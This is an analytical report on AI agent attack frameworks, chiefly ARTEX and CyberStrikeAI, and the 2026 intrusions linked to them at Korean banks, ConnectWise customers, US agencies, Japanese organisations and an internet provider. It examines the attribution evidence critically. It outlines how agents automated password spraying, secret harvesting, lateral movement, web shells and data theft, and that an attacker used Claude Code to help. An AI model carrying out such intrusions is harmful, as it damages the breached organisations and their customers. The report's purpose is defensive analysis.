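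Lin and colleagues also found weaknesses that resemble those in Check Point's study. The AI systems reported more false vulnerabilities than the human testers and had trouble with graphical interfaces. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the university's security staff knew about it and did not try to shut the participants out.

The success of ARTEMIS is consistent with the failures on the ten consoles. The experiment scored participants on finding ways in and proving that they worked. The agents in Check Point's study also found ways in, but their worst failures came afterwards, when they collected certificates that no longer worked or mistook an accepted request for a payment. A human thief would face the same obstacles, and skill at finding vulnerabilities might not help much with them.

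The experiment cannot show what a beginner would achieve, because ARTEMIS's designers ran it themselves and the human participants were all professionals. A direct test would give one group of beginners an AI attack framework and another group ordinary hacking tools, then have both attack a practice network. It would also need to score whether they could tell real successes from false ones.

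## Intrusions in which investigators found ARTEX

Investigators have tied ARTEX to break-ins at South Korean banks, at customers of the American software company ConnectWise and at several other organisations. The published evidence that ARTEX was used is strongest in the South Korean case. A breach at the CIA has received more attention, but the evidence linking it to ARTEX comes from what officials and unnamed sources have told reporters.

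### South Korean banks, September and October

By 9 October, at least nine South Korean banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local reports, according to *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal. Shinhan Bank said the attackers had compromised the personal information of about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank reported a leak affecting 119 customers.

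*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that regulators later confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies and the exposure of data on roughly 100,000 people. That count covers the whole sector, so it may include break-ins by other attackers.

CrowdStrike knew about ARTEX because it found the attacker's servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), open directories on the servers held ARTEX configuration files and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can also run commands. The targets in these records overlapped with the banks named in earlier news reports, so CrowdStrike could link the servers to the break-ins with high confidence.

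How ARTEX and Claude Code divided the work is less clear. The ARTEX copy ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker ran some Claude Code sessions on two other models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so a report that the attacker "used Claude" may refer to the Claude Code program and not always to a Claude model.

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Moon that the attacker was relatively unskilled. When asked what the AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers said, "All of it." He mentioned SQL injection, an attack in which a website passes the intruder's commands to its database, and finding weaknesses in websites. But he was talking about all the AI tools together, so his answer does not show how much ARTEX contributed.

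Claims Journal reports that the attacker asked Claude where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data and for help finding groups that trade it on Telegram, a messaging service. CrowdStrike considers the attacker financially motivated, and these requests support that view. However, Bot Mutiny reports that the records contain no specific plan for making money. The attacker may have stolen the data before looking for a buyer.

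CrowdStrike has not attributed the attack to a known group. It judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, citing the Chinese-language prompts and the use of a Chinese-made tool. The prompts are better evidence of the attacker's language than the choice of tool. Using ARTEX in September was still some evidence, because the popular English translation did not appear until 8 October, but it would be much weaker evidence for an attack in November.

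The company also found a session in which someone asked Claude to write a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Maoming, a city in southern China. CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker but cannot confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). A man who answered a call to a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter.

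### ConnectWise customers, October

ConnectWise makes software for managing other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' data out of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so customers give it standing permission to access their accounts. In October, attackers with stolen Cloud Backup credentials used that permission to get into customers' systems, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026).

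On 21 October, Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state and active since 2021. The company said the group had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since as early as September.

Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that just before the attack on ConnectWise, Storm-0940 spent four days, ending on 14 October, trying likely passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft saw more than 151,000 failed logins and describes the effort as unsuccessful.

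Greig adds that nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout, meaning the service had temporarily closed the account after too many wrong passwords. A locked account usually rejects the right password too, so most of these attempts were probably wasted. An agent that read the results and adapted should have slowed down. Either the agents did not adapt, or ARTEX was using an ordinary program that continued despite the lockouts.

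The next day, the group used ConnectWise apps to try to sign in to more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has not said how many tenants the group compromised, and a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the intruder read or stole anything. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) points out that headlines saying a Chinese AI agent had hacked all of them were exaggerated.

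In some tenants the agents went further. According to Kapko, they surveyed the user directory, changed application credentials so that they could return, and altered groups and privileged roles. Disconnecting the backup service afterwards might therefore not have removed the intruder, a concern that EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) also raises.

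Microsoft wrote that ARTEX had helped the group reach these tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". Kapko's chronology gives 2,900 a minute as the peak rate of the password guessing that ended on 14 October, so the figure probably describes that failed guessing rather than how fast the group reached the tenants. The peak cannot have lasted more than about 52 minutes, because the group made only 151,000 attempts.

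Greig reports that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but that in several cases the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

Some of the evidence for the group's identity is public. ConnectWise published IP addresses from the attack, and Microsoft matched them with addresses from its own investigations. Neither Kapko nor Greig reports how Microsoft recognised ARTEX.

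The published details also do not explain how the group obtained the Cloud Backup credentials, which made the rest of the attack possible. In its one-sentence summary of *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft says only that the group used ARTEX to "accelerate" the compromise. This claim fits the published details better than the title, which implies that ARTEX played a large part in the attack.

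ConnectWise shut down several services on Saturday 17 October and began to restore them in phases four days later.

### Crafty Falcon, leaked secrets and Storm-3358

On 4 November, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, warned financial and cryptocurrency organisations about a group it calls Crafty Falcon. Poireault reports that the group had targeted them in successive attacks with ARTEX, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI.

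His account does not identify any victims, damage or country of origin, or specify what each framework was used for. Crafty Falcon might have used ARTEX to survey its targets and another framework to break in, or tried all three and succeeded with one. The case is good evidence that attackers combine frameworks, but it provides little information about what ARTEX can do.

Microsoft described another campaign the next day, in *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026). Attackers had used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to cloud services. Developers sometimes publish these by accident in their code. The attackers' AI agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the organisations that owned them.

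*Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case in which an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub to taking data from an Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing passwords and encryption keys. That pace would leave a person little time to read the results and choose each step. The target was also easy, since a working credential was already public.

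A second Microsoft post that week, *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026), is about a group called Storm-3358. Microsoft says the group is motivated by money and began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October, around the time news of the South Korean attacks made the framework famous.

### Google's November finding

On 16 November, Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report on how attackers use AI. In the report's full title, Google says that "agentic threat activity" has crossed "a significant threshold". The news site SecurityWeek covered the report the next day under the headline *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026).

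Weaponising a flaw means turning it into a working attack. A program that did this without a person's help would be doing some of the most skilled work in an intrusion. Signing in with a leaked secret, by comparison, requires no new attack code.

The headline alone is not a reason to count Google's finding as an ARTEX case, because neither the headline nor its summary names the framework. The opening of Google's report does not identify it either, since it refers to multi-agent frameworks in general and links to Google's October guidance on ARTEX and similar programs. ARTEX is only one of the candidates, as Unit 42 has reported that attackers used Cairn to break into organisations autonomously.

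### The breach at US intelligence agencies

On 24 November, the New York Times reported that hackers had entered a system that American spy agencies use to analyse public and commercially available information. The Straits Times also ran the article, under the title *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The article names the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps.

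Other news organisations confirmed the breach. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source who said the breach did not involve classified networks or information. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites one source who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption was over.

Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) quotes a CIA official who acknowledged a disruption to an unclassified network, and an official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence who said that critical capabilities and classified systems had not been affected. Neither quotation mentions ARTEX, and Starks's article doesn't either.

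Some of the New York Times' anonymous sources believed that the hackers had used ARTEX. Nextgov, a website about government technology, reported the same belief, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026). The second report adds some support, but the two outlets may have spoken to the same people. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted on 25 November that neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had confirmed the use of ARTEX. Nobody had published how the hackers got in, or any indicators that outsiders could check.

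The Straits Times reports that investigators did not know who was responsible, but that two people said early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China. By then copies were freely available in English, so almost anyone could have been using the framework. The suspicion of China also depends partly on the hackers having used ARTEX, which is uncertain.

In early December, Constantin relayed a further New York Times report in which officials tied ARTEX to break-ins at both the CIA and the FBI. The November article had mentioned the breach of an FBI crime database as a separate event and did not link it to ARTEX. The later report makes ARTEX's involvement more likely, but outsiders are still relying on what officials told the newspaper.

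The stolen information could be useful even if all of it was public. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary could learn from it which topics the analysts were following, and therefore what American intelligence cared about or had missed.

### Six groups with ARTEX in their toolkits

Microsoft's broader report of 25 November, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), names six groups that have used the framework: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In Microsoft's naming system, "Typhoon" means a group based in China and "Sleet" one tied to North Korea.

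Salt Typhoon is the best known of the six. In December 2024, more than a year and a half before ARTEX came out, the White House confirmed that the group had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies.

Microsoft says the groups use ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, such as surveying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. Neither Markovic nor Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, describes a victim that Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon or either North Korean group breached using ARTEX. The finding therefore shows that these four groups use ARTEX, but not what they have achieved with it.

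Microsoft considers behaviour the most reliable sign of ARTEX because operators can change their IP addresses and browser labels. ARTEX sends many kinds of request in a short time, and either retries variations of a failed technique or moves to the next stage faster than a person could.

This is more useful for stopping an attack than for identifying the program behind it. A copy of PentAGI or Cairn with a fast model might look much the same. Microsoft adds that ARTEX can sometimes be identified by the tools it includes, but these are common penetration-testing tools that other frameworks can also run. The company may well have better evidence for particular cases, such as files from an attacker's server. Without such evidence, behaviour can only indicate that the attacker used ARTEX or a similar program.

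Markovic also reports that in November, ThreatBook, the company that had bought CyberStrikeAI, claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling access to a version called ARTEX Pro. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

More victims have been reported than these cases cover. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) lists the European Commission and 123 Reg, a British domain registrar, among the targets of campaigns linked to ARTEX. Greig mentions Japanese financial institutions and a report in which the security company Zscaler found attacks on dozens of industries in several countries. A target is not necessarily a victim, as the 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants illustrate.

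### How much of the work ARTEX did

| Targets | Suspected attacker | Reported role of ARTEX | Reported damage | Public basis for naming ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, late September to early October | A Chinese speaker after money (moderate confidence) | Helped find flaws and break in, alongside Claude Code | Data on about 25,000 Shinhan and 119 KB Kookmin customers | Configuration files on the attacker's server |
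| ConnectWise customers, October | Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | Sped up scanning, password guessing and misuse of the backup application | Services offline for days; number of compromised customers undisclosed | Microsoft's statement |
| Indian financial and cryptocurrency firms, warning of 4 November | Crafty Falcon | One of three frameworks in use | No figure given | CERT-In's statement |
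| Organisations with secrets on GitHub, report of 5 November | More than one attacker | Found secrets, after which agents acted inside the organisations | Data from a key store in one case | Microsoft's statement |
| US intelligence agencies, report of 24 November | Unknown; some sources suspect China | Not described | Some unclassified information | Officials and anonymous sources |

Agents most clearly carried out the intrusions in the cases involving leaked secrets and ConnectWise tenants. In both, Microsoft describes what the agents did after getting in, when a script written in advance would have been more likely to encounter something its author had not foreseen. According to the South Korean records, AI did most of the technical work for a person who probably could not have done it alone, but that work was split between ARTEX and Claude Code.

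CrowdStrike's transcripts from the spying group VAPOR PANDA are more direct evidence, because they separate the operator's instructions from the agents' actions. An investigator with only a victim's logs has to guess from the timing what the operator did and what the agents did. A five-minute theft is hard to explain without automation, but an experienced team with good scripts could also gain privileged access to a poorly protected network in three hours.

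The public evidence on Crafty Falcon and the American spy agencies indicates only that ARTEX was present, and even that is uncertain for the spy agencies.

### Whether older tools would have been enough

All of these victims appear to have had defences that attackers could have beaten without an AI attack framework. A stolen password works equally well whether a person, a script or an AI agent uses it. Microsoft says ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques" and relies on existing penetration-testing tools.

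The intruder at the South Korean banks got in mostly through supporting systems for employees and loan brokers, and not through the core banking platforms. Meyers told Moon that the attack succeeded because those supporting systems had poor security, and that banks that tested only their central systems had left the others exposed. SQL injection is also much older than language models, and hackers have long had free programs that automate it.

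Attackers have also reached businesses through companies like ConnectWise before. In 2021, criminals compromised about 60 direct customers of Kaseya, which makes similar management software, and through them reached around 1,500 other businesses, according to The Record. Attackers also exploited ScreenConnect, a ConnectWise product, in 2024. The security company Arctic Wolf notes that in May 2025 ConnectWise disclosed another incident, which affected a very small number of ScreenConnect customers, and attributed it to a nation-state.

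Intrusions into financial companies were also already becoming more common. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in May, two months before ARTEX came out, that intrusions in which a person works through the network by hand had risen 43% worldwide over two years.

But even when older tools could have breached a system, somebody with the right skills had to choose it and spend the time. If Meyers is right about the South Korean attacker's skill, the banks had been safe from that person because the work was too hard, and AI removed that protection without defeating any of their technical defences. A more skilled criminal could have robbed the same banks in August, but might have had better-paying targets.

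A slower attacker might also have missed some ConnectWise customers. Storm-0940 turned to the service on 15 October, and ConnectWise shut it down two days later. A simple script could have tried the stolen credentials on 2,250 tenants in that time. Exploring the tenants takes longer, since each has its own users, groups and applications. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 375 hours, whereas many agents can work at once. Microsoft has not published enough to show whether the agents reached any tenants that a human team would not have reached before the shutdown.

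Attackers can get most of this advantage from other AI tools. In June 2026, before ARTEX's release, suspected Chinese hackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek against government and financial systems in four countries, according to *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), a report from Hunt.io. ARTEX packages similar abilities so that an attacker has less to assemble. That probably matters most to people like the South Korean attacker, and much less to a group such as Storm-0940 that has been breaking into networks for five years.

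### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

A case becomes public only if somebody detects the intrusion, recognises ARTEX and decides to publish. Each of these steps leaves some attacks out.

CrowdStrike recognised ARTEX in South Korea because the attacker had left directories open to the internet. The hackers Hunt.io found in June made the same mistake. Like Check Point's ten open databases, this kind of evidence comes mostly from careless attackers.

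Identifying ARTEX by its behaviour introduces a similar bias. Greig reports that ARTEX does not conceal its activity by default. Investigators who look for bursts of fast, varied requests will therefore find operators who kept the original settings. An operator who slowed the agents down would produce fewer such bursts, and an investigator might mistake the agents' activity for a person's.

Much of this record comes from Microsoft, which can detect some kinds of attack far more easily than others. Because it runs the login systems for Microsoft 365, it could count 151,000 failed logins at eight organisations that may have noticed little themselves. An attack on a company's own servers might leave no trace that Microsoft can see. This is part of the reason Microsoft 365 features so prominently in the ARTEX cases.

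Banks and government agencies are also more likely to appear in this section than the unlicensed businesses that some ARTEX operators have attacked, because customers and journalists ask a bank about a leak and a regulator may require the bank to report it.

Security companies choose which investigations to publish, and naming a well-known framework now brings more attention. Microsoft published its report on the six groups on 25 November. Four days later, it published a post recommending its own product against the framework. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) does not make the report wrong, but a report on an equally serious attack with a little-known framework would have been less useful for selling that product.

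The cases also cannot show what share of attacks involve ARTEX, because nobody has published how many intrusions of any kind these companies investigated over the same months. If CrowdStrike or Microsoft released that total along with its number of ARTEX cases, readers could tell whether the framework appeared in one in ten of that company's investigations or one in a thousand.

The FBI dates the first malicious use of ARTEX to August, but the earliest campaigns described here began in September, so some attacks are missing. There may have been only a few, since few consoles were online in August. Their victims may have blamed an ordinary hacker, because ARTEX did not become widely known until October.

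## CyberStrikeAI and its use in 2026

Attackers had other AI attack frameworks before ARTEX came out. A developer in China who goes by Ed1s0nZ posted the first CyberStrikeAI code on GitHub on 8 November 2025, about eight months before Autumn-27 released ARTEX. Security companies have linked CyberStrikeAI to attacks on firewalls around the world, on organisations in Japan, and on the education sector in Africa and Latin America. Microsoft has also described its use in an intrusion at an internet provider.

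CyberStrikeAI is much less common than ARTEX, although it appeared earlier. Shadowserver's scans in late November found around 500 exposed CyberStrikeAI consoles, about a fifth of the ARTEX figure.

### Ed1s0nZ and ThreatBook

Most of the public information about the developer, Ed1s0nZ, comes from *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, a post by Team Cymru, which sells records of internet traffic to security teams. Ed1s0nZ's other projects include PrivHunterAI and InfiltrateX, which both look for flaws that would give an ordinary user an administrator's rights. PrivHunterAI does this with models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and GPT. Team Cymru takes the projects as signs of an interest in breaking into systems, though its list also includes a program that puts invisible watermarks in documents.

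Team Cymru believes that Ed1s0nZ has "some ties to the Chinese government". In December 2025 the developer submitted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project, run by a team at the Chinese security company Knownsec. According to earlier research cited by Team Cymru, Knownsec works for the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. In January 2026 Ed1s0nZ added an award to their GitHub profile. China's national vulnerability database, which the ministry oversees, gave the award for an individual's contributions in 2024.

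These contacts are with organisations that also serve the state, but they don't show that Ed1s0nZ worked for the ministry or wrote CyberStrikeAI for it. Developers share their projects to attract users, and it is normal to list an award for reporting flaws on a professional profile.

Ed1s0nZ later deleted the mention of the award. Team Cymru first describes the deletion as "potentially" an attempt to cover up the connection, but by the end of its post says it "points to an active effort" to hide it. Team Cymru gives no further evidence for the stronger wording.

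ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI toward the end of September 2026, according to The Hacker News. By 10 October the project's GitHub page was under a different account name, which fits a handover to a new owner. It is unclear whether Ed1s0nZ sold the project personally, took a job at ThreatBook or worked on the project after the sale. Team Cymru's suspicions about the developer are not evidence about ThreatBook, because its post covers the period up to February and does not mention the company.

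Responsibility for the attacks depends partly on when ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI. The firewall attacks took place early in 2026, when the developer still owned the program. The attacks on Japanese targets came in October, when ThreatBook owned it, and ThreatBook continued to give the code away until 26 November. However, those attackers could have been using a copy they had downloaded before the sale.

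### How the program is organised

CyberStrikeAI is written in Go, like ARTEX, and its users follow its work on a web dashboard. The project's description, quoted by Team Cymru, lists more than 100 security tools and an "intelligent orchestration engine", which presumably connects those tools to the language model.

The description also mentions predefined roles and a library of skills, which are typically instructions for particular jobs, such as examining a login page. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the program can look up stored knowledge and analyse attack chains, in which one weakness leads to another.

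A later version of the project page emphasises human oversight, evidence and replay "in one auditable workspace". These features would suit professional testers, who have to show clients which machines they tested and how they confirmed each weakness. The same records could help a criminal repeat a successful break-in. They also help investigators when an operator leaves a server open, as happened with the attacks on Japanese targets.

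The clearest reported difference between CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX is how they control hacked machines. ARTEX comes without a traditional command-and-control framework, whereas in the Japanese case CyberStrikeAI automated command-and-control along with the rest of the attack. An operator with this setup can plan an intrusion and direct the hacked machines from one place. The comparison is not exact, because the Japanese case involved one attacker's server, and that attacker may have added their own components.

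### The server behind the FortiGate attacks

In February 2026, Amazon's threat researchers reported that an unknown attacker had used AI services, including Claude and DeepSeek, to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. FortiGate firewalls are made by the American company Fortinet and control which traffic may enter a network. Amazon also shared the IP address of a server linked to the attacker.

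Team Cymru looked up that address in its internet scan records and found a service with the name CyberStrikeAI in its banner, the short text that some programs send to anyone who connects. The company's traffic records also showed that the server had exchanged data with FortiGate devices, but those records do not include what the data contained.

The attacker therefore likely had CyberStrikeAI installed. Amazon had identified the address before Team Cymru searched for the program, which makes a coincidence less likely, though the program could have been a decoy or belonged to an unrelated user of the same server.

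There is much less evidence that CyberStrikeAI broke into the firewalls. The traffic could have come from any program on the server, including one the attacker wrote with Claude's help. The attacker also had other servers, according to *CyberStrikeAI tool adopted by hackers for AI-powered attacks*, a forum post by Brownie2019 that reproduces an article from the news site BleepingComputer. The article describes a five-week campaign against more than 500 devices, but Team Cymru's evidence covers one server and does not show how many of those devices that server contacted.

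Later coverage made the link sound firmer. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) described CyberStrikeAI as a tool that attackers had already used in a campaign against FortiGate devices. Establishing that it was used there would require something like the program's logs, listing the firewalls as targets.

### Twenty-one addresses in five weeks

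Team Cymru also searched for other servers running CyberStrikeAI and found 21 IP addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. It published the list with each server's location and the date it was last seen.

| Server location | Addresses | Last seen 23 to 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 8 |
| Singapore | 6 | 1 |
| United States | 3 | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0 |

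Sixteen of the 21 addresses (76%) were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. Team Cymru says this is expected for a tool by a Chinese-speaking developer. But people can rent servers abroad, so a server's location is weak evidence of who was using it. The server used in the FortiGate attacks was the one in Switzerland, which was last seen running the program on 30 January.

Only 11 of the addresses still showed CyberStrikeAI in the last four days of the period. As with the ARTEX consoles, the running total is well above the number online at any one time.

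Team Cymru interprets the 21 addresses as "a sharp increase in operational usage". It says few servers were running the program around its release in November 2025, but gives no number for that period. "Operational" suggests attacks, but the company links only the Swiss server to a known campaign. The other 20 could have belonged to criminals, penetration testers or people trying out a new program.

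Team Cymru correctly predicted that more people would adopt CyberStrikeAI. Nine months later, Shadowserver's figure was around 500, more than 20 times as high as Team Cymru's, although the two organisations may identify the program differently. Team Cymru also thought it highly likely that Chinese state hackers would use the tool, mainly because of the developer's contacts. Those contacts are a poor guide to who downloads a free program, since state hackers could have downloaded it without knowing anything about Ed1s0nZ.

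### Forty-four agents and targets in Japan

In the autumn of 2026, a series of Japanese companies and other organisations disclosed data leaks from their websites, and many people suspected that the attackers were using AI. Chen and Matsukawa (2026), researchers at Trend Micro's business security division, TrendAI, investigated this suspicion in *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX"), published on 23 October. They analysed three sets of exposed servers that attackers had used against Japanese targets. The servers held attack tools, target lists, results and command histories, which showed how each attacker worked.

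CyberStrikeAI was the main tool in only one of the three cases. The other two are useful for comparison because their attackers relied much less on AI.

| Role of AI | When | Targets | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI's agents ran the workflow | A short period in October | At least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan | Tested the organisations for weaknesses |
| A person led, with a language model helping to plan and to write tools | 24 days in August and September | A server for geographic data, and AI services | Stole land and business records, Windows login details and email data |
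| AI helped only to write tools and scripts | At least six campaigns from January to October | Network equipment from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, and WebLogic servers | Used published flaws and login details found in configuration files |

In the October case, the operator's platform divided the work among 44 agents. The Hacker News reports that the agents surveyed a target, looked for vulnerabilities, tested whether they were real and exploited them. It reports that the platform then handled command-and-control, persistence (keeping access after a restart or a password change), data theft and a written report.

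All 44 agents can run on one language model, so their number is a poor measure of how capable the system was. Dividing the work among them helps an operator pursue many targets at once. For example, one agent can check an old web server in Osaka while another writes up the results from Tokyo.

The platform could also produce web forms and fake login pages in Japanese, according to TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). Attackers use such login pages to steal passwords, and a criminal who could not write convincing Japanese would once have needed help to make one. TECH+ describes what the platform could do, which does not establish that anyone entered a password.

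### What succeeded, and who was in control

TrendAI says the 19 organisations "were subjected to validation activity", which means that the platform tested whether suspected weaknesses were real. An organisation could be tested without being breached, because the test might find no flaw, or the attacker might never use the flaw it found. The platform was built to go as far as stealing data, but The Hacker News does not identify a successful break-in at any of the 19.

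TrendAI found a report on each organisation, all in the same format and each with an index of evidence. These reports are a better record than an agent's claim of success because an outsider can check their conclusions against the evidence. In Check Point's study, the ARTEX agents reported thefts that had not happened.

The identical format also helps show how much of the work was automated. TrendAI concludes that the reports came from the platform's structured process, not from a person taking notes along the way. It classifies the case as "AI-driven", unlike the two cases where people did more of the work.

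A person probably still chose where to attack. Agents choosing targets at random would be unlikely to pick at least 16 of 19 organisations from one country. The operator also had targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong, which suggests a deliberate interest in East Asia. It is unclear from the reports alone whether that person approved individual steps, because software can write a uniform report whether a decision was human or automatic. It is also unknown which models the three attackers used.

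In the theft that TrendAI's analysis describes most clearly, a person led and AI assisted. The attacker got into the geographic data server because it was exposed to the internet and still had its default login details. A fully automated system or an unskilled person with the manual could have tried the same login.

That attacker also targeted AI services to get a lot of cheap computing capacity. Agents send many requests to a model, so stolen access to one could be used to run further attacks. The attacker who used AI least had been active since January and was experienced, with established routines for automating work and managing evidence. Skilled hackers evidently still get results without leaving all the work to agents.

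Three sets of servers are too few to show which approach works best. TrendAI could study them only because they were exposed, and the same selection bias affects much of the ARTEX evidence. TECH+ notes that all three had the Chinese language in common, but there is no evidence that they had the same operator.

Chen and Matsukawa found that attackers still got in through old or badly configured systems. TrendAI wrote that the attackers' work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but that AI lets them try thousands at once. This conclusion is fairly restrained for a company that sells protection against AI attacks, and it agrees with Microsoft's finding that ARTEX brings no new attack techniques.

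### Taking over whole networks

The evidence of success is stronger for a campaign against education organisations in several African and Latin American countries. The Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed the campaign in November. The Hacker News reports that the attackers used CyberStrikeAI after breaking in, and that it let them go from surveying the network to "full domain compromise".

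A domain is the system that manages the accounts and computers in an organisation's Windows network. Someone who controls it can usually read any employee's files, create new administrators and lock everyone else out. At a university, those files could include student records, payroll and research data.

Kaspersky's researchers say that in this arrangement the implant "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". An implant normally waits on a hacked machine for instructions from a person. When it is connected to an AI attack framework, the framework's agents can presumably give those instructions instead. The attacker then needs to know less about the network, because the agents can explore it from inside.

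Attackers therefore used CyberStrikeAI at different stages in the two campaigns. Against the Japanese targets, it started with machines that anyone on the internet could reach. In Kaspersky's case, the attackers used it after they were already inside, so the campaign is good evidence that the program can help take over a network, but not that it can find a way in.

### What "used alongside ARTEX" means

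News reports and official warnings often mention CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX together. This can mean that both programs were on one server, that one group used both in a campaign, or only that different attackers used them at around the same time.

The evidence is strongest that the two frameworks were used in the same period. Chen and Matsukawa recount that on 19 October the Japanese company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae reported that attackers had used ARTEX in breaches of Japanese companies. TrendAI published its CyberStrikeAI case four days later and described it as distinct from the known ARTEX attacks. Japanese organisations therefore faced both frameworks at about the same time, apparently from different operators.

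The FortiGate attacks cannot be an example of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI being used together, because they happened months before ARTEX was released. When Italian and Swiss authorities warned about automated attacks in late November, they listed both tools with Cairn, PentAGI and a program called DeepSeek Harness. The list shows which tools attackers have, but not that the same attackers use them all.

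In early November, Censys found both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI on 70 servers, about 5% of the ARTEX servers in its scan. If around 500 CyberStrikeAI consoles were already exposed then, roughly one in seven shared a server with ARTEX. The overlap is too large to be an accident, and the simplest explanation is that some operators install both, though not necessarily for attacks.

The main evidence that ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI were used in the same campaign is the Indian government's warning about Crafty Falcon, but the published account does not show whether the group used both on the same target.

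An attacker could also use both programs in a single intrusion, with ARTEX finding a way in and CyberStrikeAI taking over the network, as CyberStrikeAI did in Kaspersky's case. Neither TrendAI's case nor Kaspersky's shows evidence of this. Investigators could recognise it from the records on a server shared by both programs, if a weakness that ARTEX had found appeared soon afterwards as a task in CyberStrikeAI.

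## A CyberStrikeAI intrusion at an internet provider

An attacker with a CyberStrikeAI console broke into an internet service provider and began querying its subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command investigators recovered. By minute 13, web shells were on three more of the provider's servers. Maniath and Jasmin (2026) described the case for Microsoft on 1 December in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*.

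Microsoft has not named the provider, and according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), it has not linked the attacker to any group it tracks. The timeline is unusually detailed, but it shows what happened on the servers much more clearly than who or what chose each step.

### From a web application to the subscriber records

The attacker got in through a web application that the provider had built for itself. The application ran on an internet-facing Linux server, and the attacker could run commands on the server through it.

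The first recovered commands checked which account the attacker controlled, what that account could do and which files belonged to the application. The attacker then focused on the parts of the application that handled database access and did not survey the whole server, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

An application that shows customers their accounts has to fetch the details from a database, so it needs a password that it can read. Anyone who can run commands as the application can usually read the password too. Antipov (2026) explains in *Linux, Oracle и искусственный интеллект. Рецепт массового взлома интернет-провайдера* that the attacker found the connection settings and then used the application's own code to query an Oracle database on another machine.

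The database held subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with details of their accounts, connections and equipment. The attacker counted records and looked at samples, then combined information about the same subscribers from several tables. Microsoft has not said how many customers had their data stolen. The seven minutes ended when the attacker began querying subscriber data and do not include the time needed to copy it all. Stopping the attacker hours later could still have limited the theft.

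### Three jobs at once

The attacker was also spreading to other servers. Configuration files on the first server showed which other applications it was connected to. The attacker sent test requests to them, found one that accepted uploaded files, and used it to place the web shells on three neighbouring servers. Finding the upload function probably took the longest, since the attacker could then reuse the same route.

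Some of the hacked servers could not connect directly to the attacker's infrastructure. Within minutes, the attacker found a neighbouring server that could connect to the outside and turned it into a relay. Programs on the other servers connected to the relay, which passed their traffic on.

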